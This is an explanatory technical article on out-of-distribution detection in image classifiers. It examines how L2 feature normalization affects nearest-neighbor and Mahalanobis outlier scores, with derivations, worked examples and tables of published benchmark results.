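# Feature normalization and activation clipping in nearest-neighbor outlier detection

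## How a nearest-neighbor outlier detector works

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of recognizing inputs that differ in kind from a machine learning model's training data. An image classifier assigns any picture it receives to one of a fixed list of classes, even if the picture belongs to none of them. Sun (2023), in *Detecting and Learning Out-of-Distribution Data in the Open world*, gives the examples of a medical system that encounters a new disease and a self-driving car that encounters an unknown object on the road. A classifier's confidence is a poor way to detect such inputs. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise into a network for reading handwritten digits, and the network gave its chosen digit an average probability of 91%.

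Researchers call familiar kinds of input in-distribution (ID) and other kinds out-of-distribution (OOD). A detector computes a score for each input and compares it with a threshold. In a nearest-neighbor detector, the score is the distance between the network's internal representation of the input and its representations of training examples. Before measuring this distance, users often scale each representation to unit length (L2 normalization) and cap its unusually high values (clipping). Either step can lower the error rate by more than ten percentage points. It is not obvious how much of that gain comes from changing the geometry and how much from removing extreme values.

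### Scores from outputs and scores from distances

A neural network passes an image through a series of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. The list that comes out of the layer just before the last is the feature vector, written h, and each of its coordinates is a unit. ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, two sizes of a widely used image network, have 512 and 2,048 units there. The final linear layer then computes one output, or logit, per class:

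f_c = w_c · h + b_c

Here w_c is a list of learned weights for class c and b_c is a constant. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by taking the exponential of each logit and dividing it by the sum of all the exponentials.

The simplest OOD score is the largest of these probabilities, the maximum softmax probability, which Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed as a baseline. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so adding 5 to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, even though the overall level of the logits also carries information about familiarity. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed the energy score, the logarithm of the summed exponentials of the logits. A high score suggests that an input is ID. The paper defines "energy" as the negative of this score, so low energy suggests ID. The logarithm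 of the maximum softmax probability equals the largest logit minus the energy score. Both terms tend to be high for ID inputs, so the subtraction removes much of the difference between ID and OOD inputs. In the paper's example, a familiar photograph and a picture of a house number have nearly equal maximum softmax probabilities, 1.0 and 0.99, but energy scores of 11.19 and 7.11.

Both of these scores use h only through the final linear layer. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, argued for going back to the features themselves. Training fits the output layer to the task of separating known classes, so an input can land far from every training example and still fall deep inside one class's territory, with high confidence as the result. Their alternative is the Mahalanobis distance. It needs the mean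 feature vector μ_c of each class and one covariance matrix Σ, shared by all classes, which records how the features vary around their class means. The score is the smallest value, over all classes, of

(h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c)

The inverse matrix rescales the space so that a deviation of a given size counts more along directions in which the training features vary less.

This method treats each class as a Gaussian cloud of the same shape. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022) ran a standard test of normality on learned features, and it rejected the Gaussian assumption for each class at the 0.05 level. With thousands of examples per class, such a test will reject the assumption even when the features are close to Gaussian, and an approximate model can still rank inputs well, so the result doesn't show that the Gaussian model is a poor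 detector. It did lead them to propose a detector that assumes nothing about the shape of the clouds.

### The algorithm, step by step

The first step, done once after training, is to build a feature bank. Sun and colleagues run every training image through the network, divide each feature vector by its Euclidean length to get z = h/‖h‖, and store the results. For ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training photographs, a bank of 2,048-unit vectors takes up roughly 10 gigabytes at single precision. *Zero-Shot Test-Time Canonicalization using Out-of-Distribution Scoring* (2026) lists this memory requirement as a limitation and reports storing the vectors at half precision to reduce it.

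When a new image arrives, the detector computes its feature vector, scales it to unit length in the same way, and measures the Euclidean distance from it to each vector in the bank. The k-th smallest distance is the k-NN score, r_k. If the four smallest distances are 0.31, 0.35, 0.36 and 0.52, the score for k = 3 is 0.36. The detector does not use the neighbors' class labels.

Why the k-th neighbor and not simply the nearest? One odd training image can happen to lie close to an OOD input, but it is much less likely that fifty do. The average distance to the k nearest neighbors would serve the same purpose, and Sun and colleagues found that it performs about equally well. They preferred the k-th distance because it has a cleaner interpretation as an estimate of density. If k of the n stored vectors lie within distance r_k of a point, the density of training data around that point is approximately

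k / (c · n · r_k^(m−1))

where m is the number of units and c is a constant. (The exponent is m − 1 because vectors of unit length lie on the surface of a sphere.) A large distance thus means a low density, and a threshold on one is a threshold on the other. The authors go on to prove that the detector matches the best possible decision rule, using estimated densities, but the proof takes OOD inputs to be spread evenly over the regions where ID data are sparse. Real OOD inputs need not oblige. It's also better not to take the density values literally. With 2,048 units, a distance just 1% larger lowers the estimated density by a factor of about 700 million, so in practice the score is a way to rank inputs.

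The last step is to set a distance threshold, usually the value below which 95% of ID images fall. This requires no OOD examples. Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues (2025), in *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data*, applied the same procedure to radar images of vehicles, with a stricter threshold meant to reject only 1% of ID images. Four trained networks rejected between 1.0% and 1.7% of separate ID images, so the calibration was fairly accurate. With k = 1, the detectors also flagged between 48% and 92% of a set of clean simulated images, because the training images had contained heavy added noise, yet the networks still classified the clean images accurately. A large k-NN score is therefore evidence that an input is unusual, but not necessarily that the classifier will get it wrong.

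Sun and colleagues chose k by testing ten values between 1 and 5,000 on validation data. They used 50 for CIFAR-10 and 200 for CIFAR-100 (two collections of 50,000 small training images, with 10 and 100 classes), and 1,000 for the full ImageNet bank. The effect of k depends on its share of the bank, so when they kept a random 1% of the ImageNet vectors, they lowered k to 10. The share stayed about the same, so a given distance to the kth neighbor still indicated about the same density. Accuracy barely changed, and the time per image fell from 10.31 to 7.04 milliseconds. Computing the maximum softmax probability takes the same time, so searching the small bank added almost none.

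### FPR95 and AUROC

Papers on outlier detection commonly report two measures of accuracy, FPR95 and AUROC. FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that the detector wrongly accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ID inputs, so lower is better. The positive class is ID, which means a false positive is an OOD input accepted as ID. AUROC is the probability that a random ID input gets a more ID-like score than a random OOD input, and it does not depend on a threshold. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 50%, and a perfect detector has an AUROC of 100%.

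Suppose a detector scores twenty ID images and five OOD images by k-NN distance. Eighteen ID images score below 0.50, and the other two score 0.60 and 0.80. The OOD images score 0.50, 0.55, 0.70, 0.90 and 1.00. Accepting 95% of the ID images, or nineteen of the twenty, requires a threshold of 0.60. Two of the five OOD images fall below it, so the FPR95 is 40%. The AUROC is the share of ID-OOD pairs in which the ID image has the smaller distance. This is true of 18 + 18 + 19 + 20 + 20 = 95 of the 20 × 5 = 100 pairs, so the AUROC is 95%.

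The same detector can look excellent by FPR95 and mediocre by AUROC, or the reverse. FPR95 depends heavily on the few ID images with the largest distances, because they set the threshold, while AUROC averages over all pairs of ID and OOD images. An operation that reduces the distances of those few ID images can therefore lower FPR95 sharply while barely changing AUROC.

### The usual test sets

For networks trained on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, the usual OOD images come from SVHN (house numbers), LSUN, iSUN and Places365 (scenes), and Textures (close-ups of surfaces and patterns). For ImageNet, most papers use four sets that *MOS* (Huang and Li, 2021) assembled. Three of them contain 10,000 images each, drawn from 110 plant classes in the nature collection iNaturalist and 50 categories in each of the scene collections SUN and Places. *MOS* chose these classes and categories because they are absent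 from ImageNet. The fourth set is the 5,640 images of Textures.

Keeping ID objects out of OOD test sets is hard. *In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) found that common OOD test sets for ImageNet contain images of ImageNet objects. A detector that correctly accepts such an image is marked wrong, and many detectors did better than their published numbers after these images were removed. Results also depend on how difficult the test set is. One of the CIFAR-10 detectors of Sun and colleagues wrongly accepted 11% of OOD images on average over the five usual sets, but 39% when the OOD images came from CIFAR-100, whose pictures look much like those of CIFAR-10.

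### Two kinds of training

The results also depend on how the network learned its features. Most classifiers learn by minimizing cross-entropy, a loss that falls as the softmax probability of the correct class rises. This loss does not directly depend on the distances between feature vectors.

Supervised contrastive training (SupCon), which Khosla, Teterwak and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Supervised Contrastive Learning*, works on the representations themselves. The procedure makes two randomly altered copies of every image in a batch, computes a feature vector for each, and passes it through a small extra network that outputs a shorter vector z, again scaled to unit length. The loss for image i is the average, over all other images p of the same class, of

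−log [ exp(z_i · z_p / τ) / Σ_a exp(z_i · z_a / τ) ]

where a runs over all other images in the batch and τ is a constant. The loss is small when vectors of the same class point in nearly the same direction and vectors of other classes point elsewhere. After this stage Khosla and colleagues discard the extra network, freeze the rest, and train an ordinary linear classifier on the features.

Comparing a k-NN result from a SupCon network with an energy result from a cross-entropy network does not isolate the effect of the score, because the networks also differ. Sun and colleagues trained their SupCon networks for longer on CIFAR-10 (500 passes through the data against 100), and their SupCon network was the more accurate classifier on ImageNet (79.10% against 75.08%). SupCon training also compares features only by direction, as a detector with L2 normalization does. Sun and colleagues ran all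 their tests of individual design choices on the SupCon network for ImageNet, including the one in which normalization cut FPR95 by 61 percentage points. Effects of that size may not carry over to cross-entropy networks.

### The results of 2022

The table gives the averages, in percent, that Sun and colleagues reported over five OOD test sets for CIFAR-10 (ResNet-18) and four for ImageNet (ResNet-50).

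| Score | Training | CIFAR-10 FPR95 | CIFAR-10 AUROC | ImageNet FPR95 | ImageNet AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | cross-entropy | 57.67 | 90.86 | 66.95 | 81.99 |
| Energy | cross-entropy | 38.02 | 93.05 | 58.41 | 86.17 |
| Mahalanobis | cross-entropy | 37.94 | 86.50 | 87.43 | 55.47 |
| k-NN | cross-entropy | 29.15 | 94.55 | 54.68 | 84.37 |
| Mahalanobis | SupCon | 16.52 | 97.15 | 63.24 | 80.09 |
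| k-NN | SupCon | 11.07 | 97.93 | 38.47 | 90.91 |

On the same network, k-NN beat the Mahalanobis distance every time, and on ImageNet by a wide margin. Against the energy score the picture is less clear. The lead of k-NN over energy on the cross-entropy ImageNet network, 54.68 against 58.41, comes entirely from Textures, where k-NN wrongly accepted 10.90% of the images and energy 53.72%. On iNaturalist, SUN and Places the energy score did better, and it has the higher average AUROC too. (The four separate k-NN values in fact average 54.43, so the printed 54.68 seems to contain a small slip.)

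Changing the training loss lowered the ImageNet error more than changing the outlier score did. Replacing the energy score with k-NN lowered it by about 4 points, and then replacing cross-entropy with SupCon lowered it by another 16, although the error on Textures rose slightly, to 15.55%.

Later detectors have improved on these figures. On the same four ImageNet test sets, also with a ResNet-50, *Catalyst* (Hassan, Ngo and colleagues, 2026) reports an average FPR95 of 21.89 for SCALE, which rescales activations before computing the energy score, and 17.02 for its own method combined with clipping. *MahaVar* (Kim and Yoon, 2026) averages over three ImageNet networks and a different group of test sets, and reports an average FPR95 of 63.07 for k-NN and 44.74 for a refined Mahalanobis score. On CIFAR-10, k-NN still had the best AUROC of the seventeen detectors Kim and Yoon compared, though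 several others, including the plain energy score, had a lower FPR95.

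## What scaling to unit length does to nearest-neighbor distances

L2 normalization discards the length of each image's feature vector (the feature norm) and keeps only the direction. Its effect is easiest to see by splitting Euclidean distance into a part due to norms and a part due to angles.

### Norm and angle in a Euclidean distance

Take two feature vectors u and v with an angle θ between them. Multiplying out the squared distance gives

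‖u − v‖² = ‖u‖² + ‖v‖² − 2‖u‖‖v‖ cos θ

Subtracting 2‖u‖‖v‖ and adding it back turns this into

‖u − v‖² = (‖u‖ − ‖v‖)² + 2‖u‖‖v‖(1 − cos θ)

The first term is the squared difference between the norms, so it is zero when the two vectors are equally long, whatever their directions. The second term grows with the angle between the vectors and is proportional to the product of their norms, so a given angle produces a larger distance between two long vectors than between two short ones.

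After L2 normalization both norms equal 1. The first term vanishes, and the squared distance becomes

2(1 − cos θ)

The squared distance between unit vectors runs from 0 for vectors that point the same way to 4 for opposite vectors. It falls as the cosine rises, so the k-th nearest neighbor by normalized distance is also the k-th most similar vector by cosine, and every threshold on the distance corresponds to a threshold on the cosine. *OODD* (2025) points out that the two give the same decisions and that the cosine takes less computation, since for stored unit vectors it needs only a dot product. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) defines the k-NN baseline as the cosine distance, rather than the Euclidean distance, to the k-th nearest training feature.

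Ranking unit-length features by distance is equivalent to ranking them by cosine similarity when the score uses only the k-th neighbor, but not when it averages over k neighbors. Suppose one input has two neighbors at cosines 0.9 and 0.5, and another has both at 0.72. The second input has the higher average cosine (0.72 against 0.70), but the first has the smaller average distance (0.724 against 0.748). Such differences in ranking are small.

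### How raw distances reverse the order

Suppose an ID image has a feature vector of norm 20, and its neighbor in the feature bank also has norm 20, at a cosine of 0.9. The squared distance between them is (20 − 20)² + 2 · 20 · 20 · (1 − 0.9) = 80, so the distance is 8.94. An OOD image has a feature vector of norm 8, and its neighbor has norm 10, at a cosine of 0.7. The squared distance is (8 − 10)² + 2 · 8 · 10 · (1 − 0.7) = 52, so the distance is 7.21. The detector therefore ranks the OOD image as more likely to be ID, even though the angle between it and its neighbor is larger. After normalization, the distances are 0.447 for the ID image and 0.775 for the OOD image, so the detector ranks them correctly.

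The table adds two variations on the OOD image.

| Input | Norm of input | Norm of neighbor | Cosine | Raw distance | Normalized distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ID | 20 | 20 | 0.9 | 8.94 | 0.447 |
| OOD, short neighbor | 8 | 10 | 0.7 | 7.21 | 0.775 |
| OOD, long neighbor | 8 | 20 | 0.7 | 15.49 | 0.775 |
| OOD, well-aligned long neighbor | 8 | 20 | 0.95 | 12.65 | 0.316 |

A short OOD vector causes the error only if the bank also contains short vectors. In the third row, the neighbor has a norm of 20 and the OOD image is 15.5 away, so the raw distance flags it correctly. Changing the OOD image's norm would barely reduce this distance, because a vector at angle θ to v can come no closer to v than ‖v‖ sin θ, which is 14.3 here. At a cosine of 0.7, the OOD image can be within 8.94 of a neighbor only if the neighbor's norm is below 12.5.

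"Short" is relative to the ID images that set the threshold. An ID image of norm 40 whose neighbor also has norm 40, at a cosine of 0.9, is 17.9 away from it. If more than 5% of ID images are at least this far from their neighbors, a threshold that accepts 95% of ID images must be at least 17.9, and even the OOD image at 15.5 is accepted as ID. The result therefore depends on how widely norms vary among ID images.

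Before scaling, short vectors all lie near the origin and therefore near each other. Vectors of norm 8 and 10 are only 12.8 apart even at a right angle, while two vectors of norm 30 at a cosine of 0.9 are 13.4 apart. A short test vector can therefore be close to its k-th nearest neighbor even when few training vectors are short. With k = 1,000 and the full ImageNet bank, fewer than one training image in a thousand has to have a short vector, and these images can belong to any class.

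Normalization does harm in the last row of the table. The OOD image's feature vector points in almost the same direction as a training image's but has less than half the norm. Its raw distance is therefore larger than the ID image's, while its normalized distance is smaller. Normalization also does harm when an OOD vector is unusually long, because the raw distance would flag it for its length alone. Whether normalization helps overall depends on which kind of error is more common in a given network, which can only be determined by experiment.

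### The ablation of Sun and colleagues

Sun and colleagues tested normalization on one network, the SupCon ResNet-50 for ImageNet, and report that it improved FPR95 by "61.05%", to 38.47%. The improvement is probably in percentage points, because they also give the difference between 63.24 and 38.47 as "24.77%". In that case, the unnormalized detector wrongly accepted 99.5% of OOD images. If the improvement is a relative reduction, the detector accepted 98.8%.

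Under either reading, the unnormalized detector did worse than guessing, since a random score would accept 95% of OOD images at this threshold. If 99.5% is the mean over the four test sets, the detector did worse than guessing on every one, because it must have accepted at least 98% of the images in each. That includes Textures, the easiest set for the normalized detector. The raw distances were therefore misleading as well as noisy, because very large distances were rarer among OOD images than among ID images.

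Sun and colleagues also plotted histograms of the norms and distances. ID images had larger norms than OOD images, and their raw k-NN distances were often large. After normalization, the ID distances were smaller than the OOD distances. Sun and colleagues conclude that the larger ID norms inflate the distances between ID images.

This is probably right, but for the detector to fail this badly, norms must also vary a great deal among the ID images. If every ID vector were equally long, short OOD vectors would mostly lie far from the bank, as in the third row of the table. One way to test this would be to remove the shortest vectors from the bank, but the paper has no such experiment.

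The result also comes from a single network, and Sun's 2023 dissertation repeats it without adding another network. Norms differ a lot between networks, and Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, dispute the claim that OOD images generally have smaller norms. For ordinary classifiers, Sun and colleagues say that plain nearest-neighbor distance performs poorly but give no number.

### Does SupCon training leave the norm free?

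A SupCon network may be an unusually hard test for raw distances. Its loss depends only on unit-length vectors, so if nothing in training controls the feature norms, they could take almost any value. In cross-entropy training, by contrast, the norm affects the loss directly, because a longer h spreads the logits further apart.

Draganov, Vadgama and colleagues (2025), in *On the Importance of Embedding Norms in Self-Supervised Learning*, worked out what losses of this type do to norms. Let z be the vector that enters the loss, before scaling. Lengthening z doesn't change the loss, so the gradient has no component along z and is always at a right angle to it. For a pair of matching examples at an angle φ, the pull that draws z towards its partner has size

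sin φ / ‖z‖

A step at a right angle to a vector makes it longer, because by Pythagoras the new squared norm is the old squared norm plus the squared length of the step. The training steps therefore increase the norm, even though the loss does not depend on it. In a real network, all images share the same weights, so the norm need not grow for every image at every step. Many training procedures, including that of Sun and colleagues, also use weight decay, which counteracts the growth by shrinking the weights.

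Norms grow unevenly during training. In a simulation, Draganov and colleagues drew about 4,000 points around four class centers and trained a small network on them with a supervised contrastive loss. Points in dense regions, which receive the most updates in similar directions, ended up with larger norms. No point with close neighbors had one of the smallest norms. When the researchers made some classes more common than others, those classes had larger norms on average.

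This kind of training doesn't fix the norm at any value, but typical images tend to get long vectors and unusual ones short vectors. A feature bank with both kinds of image would contain the short vectors required for the reversal.

This is less certain for the vectors Sun and colleagues used. Draganov and colleagues studied the vector that enters the loss, which in SupCon is the 128-unit output of the small extra network. The nearest-neighbor search uses h, the 2,048-unit vector one stage earlier. The loss does not depend at all on the norm of h if the procedure also scales h to unit length before passing it on. The same is true if the extra network has only linear layers and ReLUs (which replace negative values with zero) and no constant terms, because doubling h then doubles the output, and the final scaling cancels the factor. With constant terms, the norm of h has some influence on the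 loss. Norms in a cross-entropy network arise differently.

### Normalization as a kernel

The best evidence on cross-entropy networks comes from a different detector, presented in *Kernel PCA for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Fang, Tao and colleagues, 2024). The paper starts from the observation that L2 normalization is the feature map of the cosine kernel. A kernel is a function of two vectors u and v that equals the inner product of φ(u) and φ(v), where φ is a fixed transformation called the feature map. For L2 normalization, φ(h) = h/‖h‖, and this inner product is the cosine of the angle between u and v.

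This does not change k-NN scores, but it is a reason to try the same transformation in a method that otherwise finds only linear structure. Fang and colleagues chose principal component analysis (PCA), which subtracts the mean of the training features and finds the directions along which they vary most. The detector keeps the leading directions, projects a test vector onto them, and measures the reconstruction error, which is how much of the vector the projection leaves out. A large error suggests that the input is OOD.

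The first method, CoP, normalizes the features and then applies PCA. The second, CoRP, adds a transformation between these steps that uses a few thousand random features to approximate the Gaussian kernel, exp(−γ‖u − v‖²). For unit vectors separated by an angle θ, this kernel equals exp(−2γ(1 − cos θ)), so it also depends only on the cosine.

Fang and colleagues tested the role of normalization by running PCA with several kernels, each with and without normalizing first. They used a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet with cross-entropy and averaged the results over the usual four test sets.

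| Kernel used with PCA | FPR95, raw features | FPR95, normalized | AUROC, raw features | AUROC, normalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain PCA; CoP when normalized) | 84.41 | 58.40 | 57.46 | 83.86 |
| Polynomial | 96.91 | 68.01 | 47.22 | 77.95 |
| Laplacian | 94.82 | 62.54 | 50.17 | 80.60 |
| Gaussian (CoRP when normalized) | 94.88 | 48.60 | 50.60 | 87.53 |

Normalization lowered the error in every row, by 26 to 46 percentage points. The first row is the cleanest comparison. Without normalization, the Gaussian and Laplacian kernels performed at chance level, and the scale of the features may be part of the reason. Fang and colleagues note that when γ is large, the Gaussian kernel is close to zero for any two different vectors, which makes PCA meaningless. Distances between raw features can be many times larger than distances between normalized ones, so a γ that suits unit vectors can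 be far too large for raw features. A poorly chosen γ could therefore account for some of the 46-point gap.

A longer paper under the same main title, by Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025), repeats the comparison with another approximation, which builds the transformation from selected training images. Normalization lowered FPR95 from 86.33 to 58.42 with the polynomial kernel and from 81.41 to 54.05 with the Laplacian kernel. For the Gaussian kernel on raw features, the paper reports an FPR95 of 38.15 and an AUROC of 35.44, which cannot both be correct. An FPR95 of 38.15 means that about 62% of OOD images score as more unusual than 95% of ID images, so the AUROC must be at least 58%. The 38.15 may be a copying error, since the same value appears in the row for the normalized Gaussian kernel.

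The 2025 paper's explanation of the benefit does not carry over to k-NN, because it depends on the step in which PCA subtracts the ID mean. If OOD vectors have different norms, their mean lies far from the ID mean, and the paper argues that this makes the projections misleading. In k-NN, subtracting the same vector from u and v leaves the distance between them unchanged.

A second mechanism resembles the one in k-NN. Leaving the mean aside, halving a vector's length halves its reconstruction error, so short OOD vectors look in-distribution. An earlier PCA method corrected for this by dividing the error by the test vector's norm, without normalizing the features first. In the 2024 comparison by Fang and colleagues, this method combined with the energy score had an FPR95 of 49.50, compared with 47.02 for CoP combined with the energy score and 58.41 for the energy score alone. Correcting for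 the test vector's length seems to bring most of the benefit, although the energy score contributes to both combinations and may hide some of the difference between the two methods.

With normalization in place, the choice between PCA and nearest neighbors matters less. Fang and colleagues compared k-NN with their two PCA methods, CoP and CoRP. On the cross-entropy ResNet-50, k-NN had an FPR95 of 53.97, compared with 58.40 for CoP and 48.60 for CoRP. On the SupCon network, both PCA methods beat k-NN, with 35.47 for CoP and 32.11 for CoRP against 38.47. Unlike k-NN, they need no feature bank at test time.

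### Where plain Euclidean distance works

Galesso, Argus and Brox (2022) provide the clearest counterexample to Fang and colleagues' view that normalization is indispensable to k-NN. Their paper, *Far Away in the Deep Space*, is about detecting unknown things in driving scenes, such as an animal on the road. They trained segmentation networks, which assign a class to every part of a picture, with cross-entropy and stored 100,000 local feature vectors from the training pictures. Their outlier score is the average Euclidean distance to the three nearest stored vectors, without normalization.

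They compared distance functions on RoadAnomaly, a set of road pictures with unexpected objects, using a transformer called Segmenter. Removing the norm by using cosine similarity instead of Euclidean distance made the detector worse. Average precision, which measures how well the score ranks anomalous pixels above normal ones, fell from 85.83 to 80.71. The false positive rate, the share of normal pixels flagged when the detector finds 95% of anomalous ones, rose from 8.26% to 13.93%.

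If all vectors had the same norm R, every raw distance would be R times the normalized one, and the rankings would agree, apart from the small effect of averaging. The five-point gap in average precision suggests that norms varied enough to carry useful information but not enough to outweigh the angles, which may be why the raw distance didn't fail here. The type of feature may explain this. Galesso and colleagues used "keys", vectors that a transformer computes to compare different parts of a picture. Transformers of this kind rescale their vectors to a standard spread just before computing the keys, which should limit the variation in norm. Plain Euclidean distance did less well on the output of the same layer, with an average precision of 71.6 against 85.4 for the keys, but the two kinds of vector also differ in other ways, and the authors don't report norms. They credit part of the success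 to the way transformers divide their features into separately computed groups, called heads. A small transformer they retrained had an average precision of 45 with one head and 80 with six.

Raw distances also did much better than chance on a convolutional network. With a ResNet-50 inside the segmentation model, the unnormalized detector had a false positive rate of 54.72% on RoadAnomaly, compared with 62.98% for the energy score. On StreetHazards, a set of synthetic street scenes, the energy score did better, at 19.31% against the detector's 25.88%. These results are modest, but far better than the unnormalized detector's result in the SupCon ablation. The comparison is loose because Galesso and colleagues took features from the third of the network's four stages and scored small regions instead of whole images. They also tested cosine similarity only on the transformer, so normalization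 might still have helped the ResNet.

Many experiments show that normalized k-NN can work on ordinary classifiers trained with cross-entropy, but they don't show whether it needs the normalization. Bukhsh and Saeed (2022), in *On Out-of-Distribution Detection for Audio with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, applied it to a network that recognizes sounds such as coughs and sneezes. Normalized k-NN had an average FPR95 of 43.94 over seven OOD sets, compared with 61.84 for the best of the three other detectors. They adopted the normalization from Sun and colleagues and did not test the detector without it.

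The error of normalized k-NN also varies widely from one network to another. On a ViT-B/16 vision transformer fine-tuned on ImageNet, the four error rates that Sun and colleagues report average 38.0%. Fang and colleagues tested the same architecture with other trained weights on the same four collections, and k-NN's FPR95 averaged 56.75%. Both used normalization, but the results differ by 19 points, so it is risky to predict the effect of normalization on one network from its effect on another. Running k-NN with and without normalization on several cross-entropy classifiers, and recording the norms in each feature bank, would test the claim directly.

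## Normalization tested on Mahalanobis distance and other density models

The broadest test of normalization, by Müller and Hein, covers 44 ImageNet classifiers, but it scores images by Mahalanobis distance instead of k-NN. The Mahalanobis detector's inconsistent performance across models prompted the test. On a vision transformer trained with augreg (a tuned mix of data augmentation and regularization), the detector wrongly accepts 31.3% of the images in NINCO, an OOD set that Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein cleaned of ImageNet objects. On SwinV2-B, a transformer that classifies ImageNet more accurately (87.1% against 84.5%), it wrongly accepts 58.2%.

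Müller and Hein traced the difference to feature norms. Their remedy, Mahalanobis++, scales all training features to unit length, computes the class means and covariance matrix from the scaled vectors, and scales each test vector the same way. The network does not need to be retrained.

### What a Gaussian model predicts about norms

In many dimensions, the Gaussian cloud that the Mahalanobis distance assumes for each class leaves little room for norms to vary. With class mean μ_c and shared covariance matrix Σ, the squared norm of a vector drawn from the cloud has the average

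tr(Σ) + ‖μ_c‖²

where tr(Σ) is the sum of the variances of all units. Müller and Hein also derive the variance of the squared norm, which simplifies to

2 tr(Σ²) + 4 μ_cᵀ Σ μ_c

Suppose there are 1,024 units, as in SwinV2-B, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The squared norm then averages 1,024 with a standard deviation of about 45, so the norm is 32, give or take 0.7. Adding more units makes the vectors longer but barely changes the spread of their norms.

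Norms vary more when a few directions hold most of the variance. To account for this, Müller and Hein sampled vectors from the Gaussians they had fitted to SwinV2-B's features, and the norms of these vectors still varied little. The norms of the real training features varied far more and had heavy tails, with extreme values much more common than in a Gaussian. Average norms also differed more between classes than in the simulation. The simulation used each class's real mean, so most of this extra difference must come from some classes being more spread out than others, which a shared covariance matrix does not allow.

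Müller and Hein confirmed the heavy tails with quantile plots. They subtracted the class mean from every training feature, sorted the values along one direction, and plotted each against the value of the same rank in a standard Gaussian. Gaussian data would give a straight line. For SwinV2-B and another transformer, DeiT3-B, the ends of the curve bent away from the line, and normalization brought them closer to it.

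Müller and Hein used a variance-deviation score to measure how well the shared covariance matrix fits the individual classes. They rescaled the space so that the shared variance was 1 in every direction, then averaged the squared difference between each class's variance and 1 over all directions and classes. Normalization lowered this score from 0.26 to 0.12 for SwinV2-B and from 0.24 to 0.15 for DeiT3-B. The square roots of the SwinV2-B scores show that a class's variance typically differed from the shared value by about 51% before normalization and 35% after, so the fit improved but was still rough. For the augreg transformer, the score was 0.05 both before and after.

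A poor fit also concentrates the rejected ID images in fewer classes. With a threshold that accepts 95% of ID images, the SwinV2-B detector rejected images from 634 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes using raw features and from 728 using normalized features. Rejecting 5% of the validation images at random would affect roughly 900 classes.

### Shrinking a vector until the detector accepts it

Müller and Hein tested the effect of length directly by multiplying the SwinV2-B feature vector of every NINCO image by a factor α and leaving the ID images unchanged. Doubling the vectors eliminated all false positives. When α was 0.5 or lower, the detector classified every NINCO image as ID, even at α = 0, where all the NINCO feature vectors are zero.

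It seems odd that a Gaussian model should find a vector of zeros familiar. The reason becomes clear from writing out the distance between a scaled vector αh and a class mean:

α² hᵀΣ⁻¹h − 2α hᵀΣ⁻¹μ_c + μ_cᵀΣ⁻¹μ_c

For large α the first term dominates, and the distance grows without limit. At α = 0 only the last term is left. The training images have an average distance of exactly 1,024 from their own class means, because each of the 1,024 rescaled directions has a variance of 1. If any class mean lies less than 32 standard deviations from the origin (32² = 1,024), the zero vector is closer to that class than the average training image is to its own. Widely varying norms make this more likely, because they increase the variance along the line from the origin to the class mean and so reduce the rescaled distance.

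The same dependence on length appears without artificial scaling. In SwinV2-B, images with longer feature vectors had larger Mahalanobis distances, whether they were ID or OOD. Normalization made this correlation much weaker. It also prevents artificial scaling from changing the detector's scores, since multiplying a vector by any positive α leaves its direction unchanged.

### Why plain images pass as familiar

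Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein found that Mahalanobis detectors often miss OOD images that should be easy to detect, such as a black square or random noise. An image with little variation tends to produce small activations, and therefore a short feature vector. Müller and Hein later ran 17 tests with synthetic images of this kind and counted a test as failed if the detector accepted 10% or more of the images.

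The raw detector failed 10 of the 17 tests on SwinV2-B and 14 on a transformer pretrained with CLIP, a method that learns from images and their captions. With normalization, it passed all 17 on both networks. Across the 39 networks for which Müller and Hein list results, normalization reduced the average number of failures from 9.1 to 3.3.

Normalization did not help every network. On ConvNeXt-B, a convolutional network, the number of failures fell only from 16 to 15, and on a DeiT3-B trained only on ImageNet it rose from 14 to 15. About three quarters of the remaining failures occurred in networks trained only on ImageNet. In these networks, the feature vectors of some plain images must also have directions similar to those of real photographs.

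Short vectors explain missed noise better than they explain missed photographs. Müller and Hein found that noise images had short vectors in most networks, but NINCO photographs often had longer vectors than ID images. The mismatch between the shared covariance matrix and the individual classes probably accounts for more of the errors on photographs.

### Results on 44 networks

Müller and Hein compared the raw and normalized scores on five OOD sets (NINCO, iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImages-O and SSB-hard). Averaged over all 44 networks, normalization lowered the FPR95 of the Mahalanobis distance from 42.5 to 34.9, and it helped on 41 of them. On NINCO alone, the average fell from 53.8 to 42.9. The table gives the overall average and six individual networks, with normalized k-NN for comparison. "Pretrained" means first trained on ImageNet-21k, a larger collection with about 21,000 categories.

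| Network | Mahalanobis, raw | Mahalanobis, normalized | k-NN, normalized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 44 networks | 42.5 | 34.9 | 48.9 |
| ResNet-50, SupCon | 95.5 | 44.5 | 47.0 |
| SwinV2-B, pretrained | 41.6 | 26.7 | 40.0 |
| ViT-B/16, pretrained, augreg2 | 54.2 | 38.2 | 47.5 |
| ViT-B/16, pretrained, augreg | 25.7 | 28.3 | 54.3 |
| ViT-L/16, pretrained, augreg | 21.0 | 23.9 | 50.6 |
| ResNet-50, cross-entropy | 49.5 | 52.0 | 67.8 |

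The largest gain by far, 51 points, came from the SupCon ResNet-50, on which the raw distance did no better than guessing. Without this network, the average gain would fall only from 7.6 points to 6.6.

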